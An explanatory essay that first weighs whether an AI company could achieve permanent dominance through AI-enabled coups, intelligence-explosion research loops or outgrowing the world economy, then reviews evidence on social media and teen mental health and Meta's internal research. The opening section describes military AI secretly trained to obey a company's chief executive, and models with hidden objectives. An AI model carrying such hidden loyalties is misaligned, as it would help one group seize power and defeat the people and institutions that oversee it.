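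Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar extend the argument to the state in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who try to seize a government illegally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least stand aside. If armed forces came to rely on AI systems, success would depend more on whom those systems obeyed. The systems might follow one leader's orders instead of the law, or a developer might secretly have trained them to serve its chief executive.

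A coup using military AI with hidden objectives is the most extreme route to corporate rule, and much would have to go wrong first. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armed forces usually buy new technology slowly. Hadshar finds this slowness only partly reassuring, because a military with little practice in vetting AI might suddenly adopt a lot of it in a crisis. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as basic and easy to detect. Detection would be harder if one company were so far ahead that only its own models were good enough to check its work, whereas several companies with models of similar quality could check each other's work.

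### Research that speeds up research

A company's lead could also compound if its AI systems help to design their successors. A feedback loop of this kind that makes progress extremely fast is called an intelligence explosion.

The first part of the loop has begun. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents, not only from better agents.

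Anthropic uses a different measure and estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate.

Neither measure shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed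 the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

An advantage of this size could greatly lengthen a company's lead if no other company had it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival and now does 1.9 months of old-pace work every month. If the rival still moves at the old pace, the leader will be nearly 14 months ahead after a year (3 + 12 × 0.9 = 13.8). If the rival speeds up equally, it stays three months of old-pace work behind but can do that work in about 1.6 months, so the lead gets shorter in calendar time. The second case looks closer to the present situation, since OpenAI and Anthropic both report that agents are doing much more of their research.

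Permanent dominance also depends on whether rivals can copy the leader's methods. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that competitors could use this information, which suggests that a leak would shrink its lead. The redactions also make it harder for outsiders to judge how large that lead is.

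The work that AI does badly may limit the loop. If AI did half of a project instantly but didn't speed up the other half, the project would go only twice as fast. OpenAI's agents have an estimated success rate of 79% in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing the code that runs and serves models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from matching the rise in coding and experiments. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

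People still set OpenAI's research priorities and choose which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One of its researchers expressed "no confidence" that humans would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Even a permanent research lead would not automatically give a company control of much of the economy. Hadshar discusses whether one company or country could "outgrow the world" by growing faster than everyone else for long enough.

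Suppose a company produces 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion out of $110 trillion, and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. No company today is that large. Walmart's revenue equals about 0.6% of world output, and much of it pays for goods that other firms made.

| Year | Company's output ($ trillion) | Rest of the world ($ trillion) | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
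| 0 | 1.1 | 109 | 1% |
| 10 | 15 | 146 | 9% |
| 20 | 209 | 197 | 52% |
| 30 | 2,882 | 264 | 92% |

The company's output starts at 1/99 of the rest of the world's. The company grows 30% a year and the rest of the world grows 3%, so that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The company reaches half of world output once the ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.26, or about 20 years. Everyone else is also about 80% richer by then, so the takeover would not feel like a collapse.

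Growth near 30% a year for 20 years has happened before. Amazon's revenue rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $386 billion in 2020, or about 28% a year. But Amazon began as a tiny part of the economy and could take customers from other retailers. A company that already produced a tenth of the economy's output would find it much harder to grow that fast. It might have to use most of its output to build more machines. Korinek thinks such a shift from consumption to investment is possible in an automated economy.

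For the calculation to come true, four conditions must hold for the whole 20 years:

- **No imitation.** If the rest of the world copied enough of the technology to grow by 15% a year, the company would need about 37 years. If everyone caught up after ten years and then grew equally fast, its share would stay at 9%.
- **No effective taxation.** A tax that took enough of the company's profits to halve its growth to 15% would delay the halfway point to about 42 years. The revenue could also help others to grow.
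- **No break-up.** A court that split the company into four equal competitors in year 10 would leave each with a little over 2% of world output.
- **No shortage of inputs.** By year 30 the company would be producing 26 times as much as the whole world does now. Korinek expects land, energy and raw materials to remain scarce even if AI and robots can do all the work. Their owners could then charge the company more, and so could a sole supplier such as ASML.

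Each of these conditions could hold for a few years, but it would be extraordinary for all four to hold for 20, particularly after the company had become large enough to alarm everyone else. According to 80,000 Hours, a leader trying to outgrow the world would also have to start with more than half of world output. The company in the example would reach that point only after 20 years. The leader would then have to give up some gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and accept the risk that a faction inside it might try the same thing.

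### Who could refuse a company without employees

If the company in the example no longer had any employees, AI systems would do its research, accounts and sales, and robots would run its buildings. There would be no staff to strike, resign in protest, take its secrets to a rival or tell a journalist what it was doing. The founder and a few directors would remain because the law still requires human officers, and they would make every important decision.

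Outsiders could still refuse to cooperate with a dominant AI company. Chipmakers could stop selling it chips, power companies could cut off its electricity, local councils could reject its new data centres, and customers could leave. Most of these refusals would fail if the company could supply itself or easily replace whoever refused, and customers could leave only if another company offered a good enough product.

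The state would be the hardest for the company to ignore. It could tax the company, fine it or send police to its data centres, which cannot be moved quickly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, the company disabled them for every customer within hours.

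A company with no employees would therefore still be subject to the law as long as the state could enforce it. The danger grows if the state also replaces its own staff with the company's AI. Tax inspectors might then need the company's models to find profits it had hidden, and generals might need its software to carry out an order against it. The company could also threaten to withdraw its AI unless the government met its demands, and a government that had dismissed half its civil servants would find it hard to refuse.

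A state's independence from an AI company matters more than the number of people the company employs. A government that kept its own experts, used several suppliers and could run essential services without any one of them could still refuse the company's demands. But if it used that strength to take over the company, the government might dominate the public instead. Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

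### Whether there would be time to respond

Past experience favours sceptics of permanent dominance. Leads in frontier AI have lasted months, and capable open-weight models have followed soon after. This record comes mostly from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it does not rule out a longer lead once AI does most of it. But to stay ahead for decades, a company would have to hold its lead far longer than any has so far.

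In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a more general reason for doubt. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of that transformation will depend on people and organisations. For example, a model might discover a promising drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years. Such delays would make it very hard for a company to grow by 30% a year across the whole economy. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would undermine attempts to keep the technology exclusive.

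*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but many factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged them around electric motors.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet automate research. When they tested frontier agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks where success is easy to check. METR's estimate mainly concerns well-defined tasks, so it is compatible with this result. A company might speed up its research a great deal by automating well-defined tasks while people still supplied the ideas.

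Slow institutions do not always protect the public. Hospitals and factories may adopt AI slowly, but regulators and courts are slow too, and a developer can improve its models inside its own data centres without waiting for any of them. Kapoor and colleagues recognise part of this problem, since they think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. The outcome depends on whether a company must go through slow institutions to gain power. It must do so to sell medicines or build power stations, but perhaps not if it only wants a research lead.

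Hadshar does not think extreme concentration is inevitable either. AI may reach a limit in persuasion or research, and an intelligence explosion may stall or never start. Developers might get more of their progress from letting models think for longer, which could be cheaper than training huge new ones and allow more companies to compete. AI could make governments more transparent and help citizens take part in decisions. People might also hesitate to use AI to seize power if they feared it would turn on them. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if models stopped improving at their level at the time of the interview, she would worry only about moderate concentration of a kind that has occurred before.

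Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised the further objection that almost nobody wants a handful of people to rule the world. Voters would lose from it, and so would most politicians, billionaires and heads of rival AI companies. Together they have far more power than any one company. Hadshar answered that they might not act in time. AI progress could be too fast for them to follow, the leading company could conceal what it was doing, and people might rely on biased AI systems for their information. Voters worried about their incomes might also demand bigger handouts instead of stronger limits on power.

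Her answer is convincing if the change takes months, but much less so if it takes 20 years, as in the growth calculation. A company could hardly conceal that it produced a tenth of world output, so the slower routes to permanent dominance can't rely on speed and secrecy alone. People would have to see what is happening and accept it, perhaps because they are getting richer, or object only after they have lost the means to do anything about it.

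Dominance can last a very long time without being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate a great deal to AI and still keep the right to make decisions, alternatives to the system they use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. 80,000 Hours argues that an AI-run regime could prevent the usual ways that regimes end, because strikes and uprisings would have no force, AI could preserve a ruler's aims after death, and a regime that ruled the whole world would face no foreign enemies. A company could reach that position only by taking over the functions of government, including the use of force. No AI company is close to this today, and a government would have many chances to stop one unless it had already handed those functions over.

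## Research on social media and young people's mental health

The argument's fifth premise is that social media platforms' record shows how companies of this kind behave. For that record to count against the companies, their platforms must have harmed young people, and the companies must have done too little about it. Academic research mainly addresses whether the platforms caused harm.

### What has got worse, and where

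Young people's mental health has worsened in many rich countries since about 2010. In the US government's survey of high-school students, the share of girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, and the share of boys rose from 21% to 29%. Cotton and Gleeson (2026) report in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed* that 39% of Australians aged 16 to 24 had a mental disorder in 2022, up from 26% in 2007.

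Life satisfaction has fallen too. PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds at school, has data for 47 countries and territories in both 2015 and 2018. Satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of them and rose significantly only in South Korea, according to Haidt and Rausch (2026) in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the 2026 World Happiness Report.

Gallup's polls, which cover more of the world than PISA, show a less widespread decline. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports that over the past decade, the average rating people under 25 gave their own lives fell by almost one point on a scale from 0 to 10 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The average for young people elsewhere rose. Both findings can be true, because PISA covers one age group over three years and leaves out many poorer countries.

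Researchers disagree about what caused the decline in young people's mental health, partly because it only loosely matches where and when they used social media. Teenagers also use these platforms in countries where young people have become happier. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 began rising after 2007, before most teenagers had smartphones. In a US government survey, the share of teenagers who had suffered major depression in the past year fell from about 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, even though teenagers kept using social media. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure.

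Other possible causes include economic trouble, anxiety about the climate, and greater awareness of mental illness, which leads more people to seek a diagnosis. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) discuss all three in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, a more sceptical chapter of the same World Happiness Report.

### Four claims that need different evidence

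The claim that social media harms teenagers may mean that an extra hour of use a day makes the average teenager slightly more depressed. Researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on a scale. On one common wellbeing questionnaire, the average score is about 51 and the SD about 7, so roughly two-thirds of people score between 44 and 58. An effect of 0.1 SD would be about 0.7 points.

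They may instead mean that social media badly hurts a vulnerable minority, such as girls with eating disorders whose feeds fill with dieting videos. An average can hide this. If one teenager in 20 got worse by 1 SD and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.05 SD.

Compulsive use is a separate problem from heavy use. One teenager may chat with friends for four hours and stop easily when dinner is ready, while another scrolls for two hours, keeps trying to cut down and fails. Haidt and Rausch estimate that around 10% of adolescents have compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

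Finally, people may have specific harms in mind, such as sexual extortion, self-harm content or lost sleep. In sexual extortion, a criminal typically persuades a teenager to send a nude picture and then threatens to publish it. Between October 2021 and March 2023, American investigators identified at least 12,600 victims under 18, mostly boys, and linked at least 20 suicides to the crime. The evidence for these deaths does not depend on studies of average screen time.

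In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 45% of American teenagers said social media hurt the amount of sleep they got. There is also some evidence linking self-harm content to self-harm. Florian Arendt and colleagues surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram were more likely to report harming themselves later, though people already at risk may also see more of it.

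Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that platforms expose millions of adolescents each year to harms such as bullying, sexual predators and violent videos. The academic dispute is mostly about effects on depression and anxiety, especially the average effects.

### Comparing heavy users with light users

The weakest and most common studies ask people about their social media use and their mood at the same time. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to show signs of depression as those who used it for less than an hour. In international data from 2022, girls' life satisfaction in most regions was highest among those who used social media for less than an hour a day and dropped sharply at seven hours or more, according to Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026*.

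A famous 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents seems to contradict this. According to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026), it found that digital technology explained only 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes did. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would score about 0.06 standard deviations lower on wellbeing.

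Both results can be true because they measure different things. The British figure compares extreme groups on depression alone, while the 2019 figure averages over all teenagers, many kinds of technology and a broad measure of wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch argue that combining data this way hides harm, citing a review of 226 studies that found almost no correlation between social media use and overall wellbeing (0.01) but larger correlations with depression (0.13) and anxiety (0.18).

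Even the larger correlations don't show whether social media use or poor mental health came first. A boy may spend his evenings on TikTok because he is already lonely. Results for teenagers who use no social media suggest that such existing differences matter. In a study of more than 100,000 Australian adolescents, moderate users had better wellbeing than either non-users or the heaviest users. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026), which is strongly critical of Haidt, reports that among boys in the last three years of school, non-users' odds of low wellbeing were three times those of moderate users. Those boys may have stayed off social media because they had few friends to follow, so giving them an Instagram account would not necessarily help.

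### Following the same teenagers for years

Cohort studies measure social media use first and mental health later, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect. Three studies published in 2026 produced different results.

In 2017, more than 5,500 Swedish pupils aged 15 and 16 answered questions about their social media habits and mental health, and researchers surveyed just over 3,000 of them again five years later. Those who had spent more time on social media had slightly more symptoms of depression and anxiety as young adults. But the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health and other differences, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Social media use during adolescence not linked to later mental ill-health* (2026). Pedro (2026) notes in *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health* that the link was no stronger for girls or poorer teenagers.

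The study measured time on social media only once, for age 15, by which point much of the harm may already have happened. If Instagram made a girl depressed at 12, the adjustment for existing mental health problems removed that harm from the result. The Swedish finding is therefore good evidence that time on social media at 15 has little lasting effect on average, but it provides little evidence about younger children.

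The Melbourne study *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys of 1,195 Australians to link social media use between the ages of 12 and 18 with mental health symptoms a year later. It compared teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one, adjusting for earlier symptoms, bullying, sleep and several other factors.

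The heavier users had about six more cases of serious depressive symptoms per 100 teenagers, roughly 28 rather than 22 (95% interval for the difference 2.7 to 9.9). If symptoms are normally distributed, that is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. Among girls aged 12 and 13, there were about 11 more cases per 100 (interval about 3 to 19). Anxiety was somewhat higher among boys who were heavier users, but almost no higher among girls who were.

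Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured vulnerability might lead teenagers both to use social media more and to become depressed. About 79% of participants had at least one missing answer over the 11 years of surveys, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They could not compare light use with no use because too few teenagers fell into each group.

The Swedish and Melbourne results are compatible, since they concern different ages and lengths of time. A University of Manchester study is harder to reconcile with Melbourne's. It followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found that increases in their social media use did not lead to more anxiety or depression the following year. One likely reason is that the Manchester study looked at what happened after use increased, while the Melbourne study compared heavy users with light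 users, who may differ in many other ways.

The choice of comparison can even reverse a result. *Social media and young people's mental health* (Pedro, 2026) describes a four-year study of 9,747 American children by Alva Tang and colleagues. Children who used social media more than usual for them had slightly worse cognitive control, which includes the ability to keep their attention on a task, two years later. Children with worse control then had slightly more depressive symptoms after another two years. But when Tang and colleagues compared children with one another, those who used more social media had better control on average.

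Each of the two steps in Tang's chain had a standardised effect of about 0.06. Multiplying them gives the effect of the whole chain, so a child whose use rose by one standard deviation would end up with about 0.0036 standard deviations more depressive symptoms by this route. That is too small for a parent to notice, though it can be detected statistically in a sample of nearly 10,000.

Most of these studies also rely on teenagers' own estimates of their use, which tend to be inaccurate. A few researchers have used better measures. Kosola, Mörö and Holopainen, for example, collected screenshots of phone usage records from 259 Finnish girls.

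### Compulsive use

Studies of compulsive social media use have found more consistent links to poor mental health than studies of hours spent on social media. A team led by Jason Nagata, a paediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, followed 11,279 American adolescents for five years, starting at an average age of 12. Those with a social media account rated themselves each year on six signs of addiction, such as constantly thinking about social media and failing to cut back. Parents reported their children's symptoms of depression and anxiety.

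*Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the middle teenage years, increases in compulsive social media use tended to precede increases in depressive symptoms, and vice versa. The researchers found this cycle most clearly among girls and did not find it for anxiety.

An earlier analysis, *Prospective Associations Between Early Adolescent Problematic Screen Use, Mental Health, Sleep*, reached a compatible result, linking compulsive phone and social media use in early adolescence to more depressive symptoms, suicidal behaviour and disturbed sleep a year later.

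These findings may exaggerate the harm, because the addiction questionnaire partly measures distress. One of its six signs is using social media to improve a bad mood, and depressed teenagers have more bad moods. Nagata's team reduced this problem by asking parents about depression, although parents miss much of what their children feel. Neither study can rule out a third cause of both compulsive use and depression, such as trouble at home. Still, if depression and compulsive use do worsen each other, a product built to be hard to put down could hurt teenagers who are already struggling while barely changing the average across all teenagers.

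### When Facebook reached the colleges

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages over about the next two years. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this rollout, which they did not control, as a natural experiment. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

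If symptoms rose over a year by 0.10 SD at colleges that got Facebook and by 0.02 SD at those still waiting, the researchers would attribute the difference of 0.08 SD to Facebook, because anything that affected all students, such as the economy, should show up in both figures. They actually estimated that Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 SD, roughly a fifth of the typical effect of losing a job. They also found signs that students had started comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers.

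The study of Facebook's spread across colleges is some of the best evidence that a platform caused harm, because students did not choose when Facebook would reach their college. The method assumes that mental health would otherwise have changed in the same way at colleges that got Facebook earlier and later. The study also concerns a product that hardly exists any more, since Facebook in 2005 was a website that students mostly visited on a computer, without short videos or an algorithm choosing what to show them next. The students were older than the girls researchers worry about most.

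Other researchers have used the arrival of fast internet in the same way. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain, England and the United States that found worse mental health afterwards, particularly among young people and often among girls. They found one study with the opposite result, in which American wellbeing improved as broadband spread between 2000 and 2008, probably because it created jobs. Broadband also brings games, pornography and streamed television, so these studies are weaker evidence about the effects of social media than the college study is.

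### Paying people to stay away

In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly choose some users to leave a platform for a time and compare them with users who stay. Random assignment keeps the comparison from being skewed by the possibility that unhappy people may use social media more. Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, two of the economists behind the Bing experiments, ran the best-known trial with two colleagues in 2018. They paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections.

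Allcott, Gentzkow and a larger team ran a similar experiment before the 2020 US presidential election, this time with researchers from Meta. Some participants stopped using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the comparison group did so for one week. Other researchers have pooled the results of many smaller experiments, in which people usually quit or cut down on social media for between a day and several weeks.

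| Experiment | Participants | Improvement (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | about 1,660 adults | 0.09 in wellbeing |
| Six weeks off Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 adults | 0.060 in emotional state |
| Six weeks off Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 adults | 0.041 in emotional state |
| Christopher Ferguson's pool of 27 experiments | mixed | 0.088 across mixed outcomes (95% interval −0.018 to 0.197) |
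| Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues' pool of 32 trials | 5,544 | 0.19 in depression, 0.28 in anxiety |

Ferguson, a psychologist, pooled the experiments and concluded that they undermine the case against social media, because the confidence interval for the average effect includes zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that he combined very different trials. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks from social media of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 standard deviations, perhaps because they missed their apps, while longer breaks improved mental health by 0.156 standard deviations.

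That explains part of the difference between the two pools, but the largest trials suggest that the true average is towards the lower end. Burnell's 32 trials averaged about 170 participants each. Small trials often exaggerate effects, because journals are more likely to publish the ones that find something. Participants also know whether they have given up Instagram, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Another reason the 2020 estimates are low is that everyone in the comparison group also took a week off.

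Few trials have tested teenagers under 18. One of the most relevant trials involved 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, some of whom limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Their depression, anxiety and sleep improved compared with those of participants who used it as usual. This supports the claim about a vulnerable minority, although distressed people who volunteer for such a trial may be the ones most ready to change. *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) reports a similar association among young adults who used social media heavily and already had symptoms of depression or anxiety.

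### Why a small average effect can matter

Many researchers would call an effect of 0.09 SD trivial. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, argues that a small effect on millions of people can add up to a great deal of harm. This argument is easiest to understand using a threshold for serious illness.

Suppose that symptoms of depression follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that 10% of teenagers pass the threshold for serious symptoms. The threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations (SD) above the average. If social media raises everyone's symptoms by 0.1 SD, the threshold is 1.18 SD above the new average, and 11.9% of teenagers pass it. Among a million teenagers, about 19,000 more would have serious symptoms, even though the typical teenager would barely notice a change.

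The number of teenagers who cross the threshold depends on who is harmed. The same average decline of 0.1 SD could occur if a tenth of teenagers got worse by a full SD and the rest were unaffected. Then 39% of that tenth would cross the threshold, and the overall share would be 12.9%, or about 29,000 more teenagers per million. But if the harm fell mainly on teenagers far below the threshold, hardly anyone would cross it.

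Haidt and Rausch use the same reasoning to reach a more dramatic estimate, that the prevalence of clinical depression could fall by about a third if young adults cut down on social media for just two weeks. A score below 41 on the wellbeing questionnaire indicates probable depression. With an average of 51 and an SD of 7, about 7.7% of people would fall below that. Burnell's trials improved wellbeing by 0.22 SD, which would reduce that share to about 5%.

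This estimate is probably too high. It uses the average effect from small trials and assumes that everyone, including the most seriously ill, would improve equally. With the 0.09 SD effect from the 2018 trial, the share would fall from 7.7% to about 6.4%, a drop of about a sixth, which would still be a good result for most public health programmes. A questionnaire score is also not a diagnosis, and someone whose score rises from 40 to 42 may feel much the same.

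### Haidt's case and the sceptics' replies

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case against social media in his 2024 bestseller, *The Anxious Generation*. In a 2026 chapter, he and Zachary Rausch separate the question of whether the platforms are safe for teenagers today from the question of whether they caused the decline in teen mental health that began in the early 2010s. They conclude that the platforms are unsafe and were probably a substantial cause of the decline.

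They propose judging safety by the standard of a civil trial, in which the jury decides what is more likely than not. They argue that wrongly restricting a safe product would mainly mean that children wait until 16 to open an account, whereas wrongly leaving a dangerous one unrestricted would harm millions. Their evidence includes the companies' internal research, academic studies, and surveys of teachers, parents and users. In one of these surveys, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok had never existed. This suggests that many people use a product they would rather be without, though it is poor evidence about the causes of depression.

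Haidt and Rausch respond to the small effects found in trials by arguing that trials on individuals miss what happens to whole groups. Once most of a class socialises online, a girl who deletes her account may lose touch with her friends, and even pupils who never joined have fewer people to meet after school. Asking one person to quit for a month does not change this. They add that a few weeks' break at age 20 cannot undo years of heavy use during puberty.

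Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found some support for the idea of a collective trap. American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But on average they would pay to have most other students on campus give up the apps along with them. These answers show that people can prefer a world without a product they keep using, but they don't measure the effect on mental health.

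The college study offers a partial test because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, so the study's estimate includes group effects. That estimate, 0.085 SD, is almost the same as the benefit individuals got from leaving Facebook in 2018. The similarity gives no sign that group effects are many times larger than individual ones, though phones and TikTok may have changed teenage social life far more than Facebook changed college life in 2005.

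The rise in persistent sadness among American girls, from 36% to 57%, corresponds to a shift of about 0.53 SD on a normal distribution. An effect of 0.085 SD would explain about a sixth of that shift, and Burnell's estimate of 0.19 SD would explain just over a third. To explain more than half, social media would need a total effect of about 0.27 SD, roughly three times the smaller estimate and 1.4 times the larger one. Group effects or years of exposure during puberty might make up the difference, but researchers have not yet shown that they do.

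Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is Haidt's most prominent critic. Odgers (2024) reviewed his book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring* and wrote that science did not support the book's claim that technology was causing an epidemic of mental illness. She restated that view in October 2026, after The Times of London suggested that Meta had paid Haidt's critics. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2026) says that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her about what she says in public.

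Odgers thinks the focus on social media distracts from stronger causes of distress. She lists violence, pressure at school and economic hardship, and notes that deaths of American parents from drug overdoses and firearms more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. She does not deny that harm happens online.

International data partly support her. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is associated with four times the gain in life satisfaction of moving from high to low social media use, according to CommBox's *World Happiness Report 2026*. Across all 47 countries in the sample, the gain is six times as large. These are correlations too, and the two causes may overlap, because a pupil is less likely to feel she belongs if her classmates spend every break on their phones.

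Other sceptics argue that the effects vary from person to person and that the international data fit Haidt's explanation poorly. Grimes and Ohakpougwu (2026) collect the objections of Odgers and five other researchers in *Panic First, Evidence Later*. Haidt and Rausch can accept that effects vary, because a product may be unsafe even if most of its users benefit. The international differences are a bigger problem for their explanation, which would also have to account for young people becoming happier in much of the world.

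The two sides disagree most directly about whether heavy social media use or depression comes first. In her 2024 review, Odgers wrote that where studies find links over time, they suggest that troubled young people use social media more or differently, not that social media makes them depressed. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this, and that recent large cohort studies more often find that heavy use precedes depression. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a review in Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, makes their case in more detail.

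Neither position fits the findings from the newest cohorts well. Reverse causation alone cannot explain the natural experiments or Nagata's results, in which compulsive use and depression each preceded the other. But the Swedish and Manchester studies make it hard to argue that more hours of use reliably lead to depression. Cotton and Gleeson reviewed 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and were surprised to find only a very weak link between time spent on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression.

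Official bodies have also split. In 2023 the US Surgeon General called for stricter limits on children's access, while the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared these two reports with advice from the American Psychological Association and found that less than 1% of the sources overlapped. The bodies also started from different burdens of proof. The Surgeon General stressed that nobody had shown the platforms to be safe enough for children, which can be true even if nobody has shown that they harm the average child.

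Better experiments could narrow the dispute. Researchers in Bradford, England, have designed a trial for about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 that randomly assigns whole year groups to cut down on social media, so that friends do it together. If Haidt is right about group effects, these pupils should improve more than volunteers in earlier trials, who cut down alone.

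## What the platforms knew and what the courts decided

The fifth premise requires that the platforms knew about the risks, played them down and kept the features that caused them. Harm to teenagers alone does not show this, because a company may sell a harmful product in good faith and fix it once it learns of the problem. The best evidence comes from the companies' own records, which employees leaked or lawyers obtained for court cases.

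Most of these records come from Meta, and its critics and opponents chose which ones to publicise. The records exist partly because Meta paid researchers to look for problems, and a company that never asked its users about self-harm would have no such findings to leak.

### The 2021 Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began reporting on them that September. Facebook's researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." They also reported that 13% of British and 6% of American teenage users who had suicidal thoughts traced those thoughts to Instagram.

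Facebook had not published this research. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health.

The company replied that the one-in-three figure referred only to girls who already had body image problems. It said that struggling girls more often said Instagram helped than that it made things worse on 11 of the 12 problems its researchers had asked about, including loneliness and anxiety. Body image was the exception. It also said that about 1% of all surveyed teenagers reported that their suicidal thoughts had started on Instagram.

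These corrections are fair, and teenagers' own beliefs about why they feel bad are weaker evidence than an experiment. But a small percentage can still be many people, since 1% of a million teenagers is 10,000. The documents are more damaging as evidence of conduct than of harm, because Facebook's researchers had identified a problem affecting a particular group and the public learned about it only through a leak.

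### A study that Meta stopped

In 2020, Meta worked with the research firm Nielsen on an experiment called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, which became public in November 2025 in a court filing by American school districts suing the platforms. The filing quoted an employee who worried that keeping the findings secret would look like the conduct of tobacco companies.

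Meta says it stopped the experiment because the method was flawed, since people who already thought Facebook was bad for them expected to feel better without it. That is a weakness of such experiments, but Meta could still have published the results with a warning about it.

However, the accusation that Meta buried the proof of harm is overstated. In the same year, Meta took part in the much larger election experiment with outside economists, who later published their finding that leaving Facebook had a small benefit.

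### What users told Arturo Béjar

From 2009 to 2015, Arturo Béjar ran a Facebook engineering team responsible for protecting users, and he returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He helped develop a survey that asked Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Béjar sent his concerns to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021, and two years later he told a Senate subcommittee that the executives had not acted on his concerns.

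Meta's public reports were much more reassuring because they used a different measure, prevalence, which is the share of all content views that involve something Meta has identified as breaking its rules. If every teenager sees 2,000 posts a week and one of them is a threat, prevalence is 0.05%, even though every teenager saw a threat that week.

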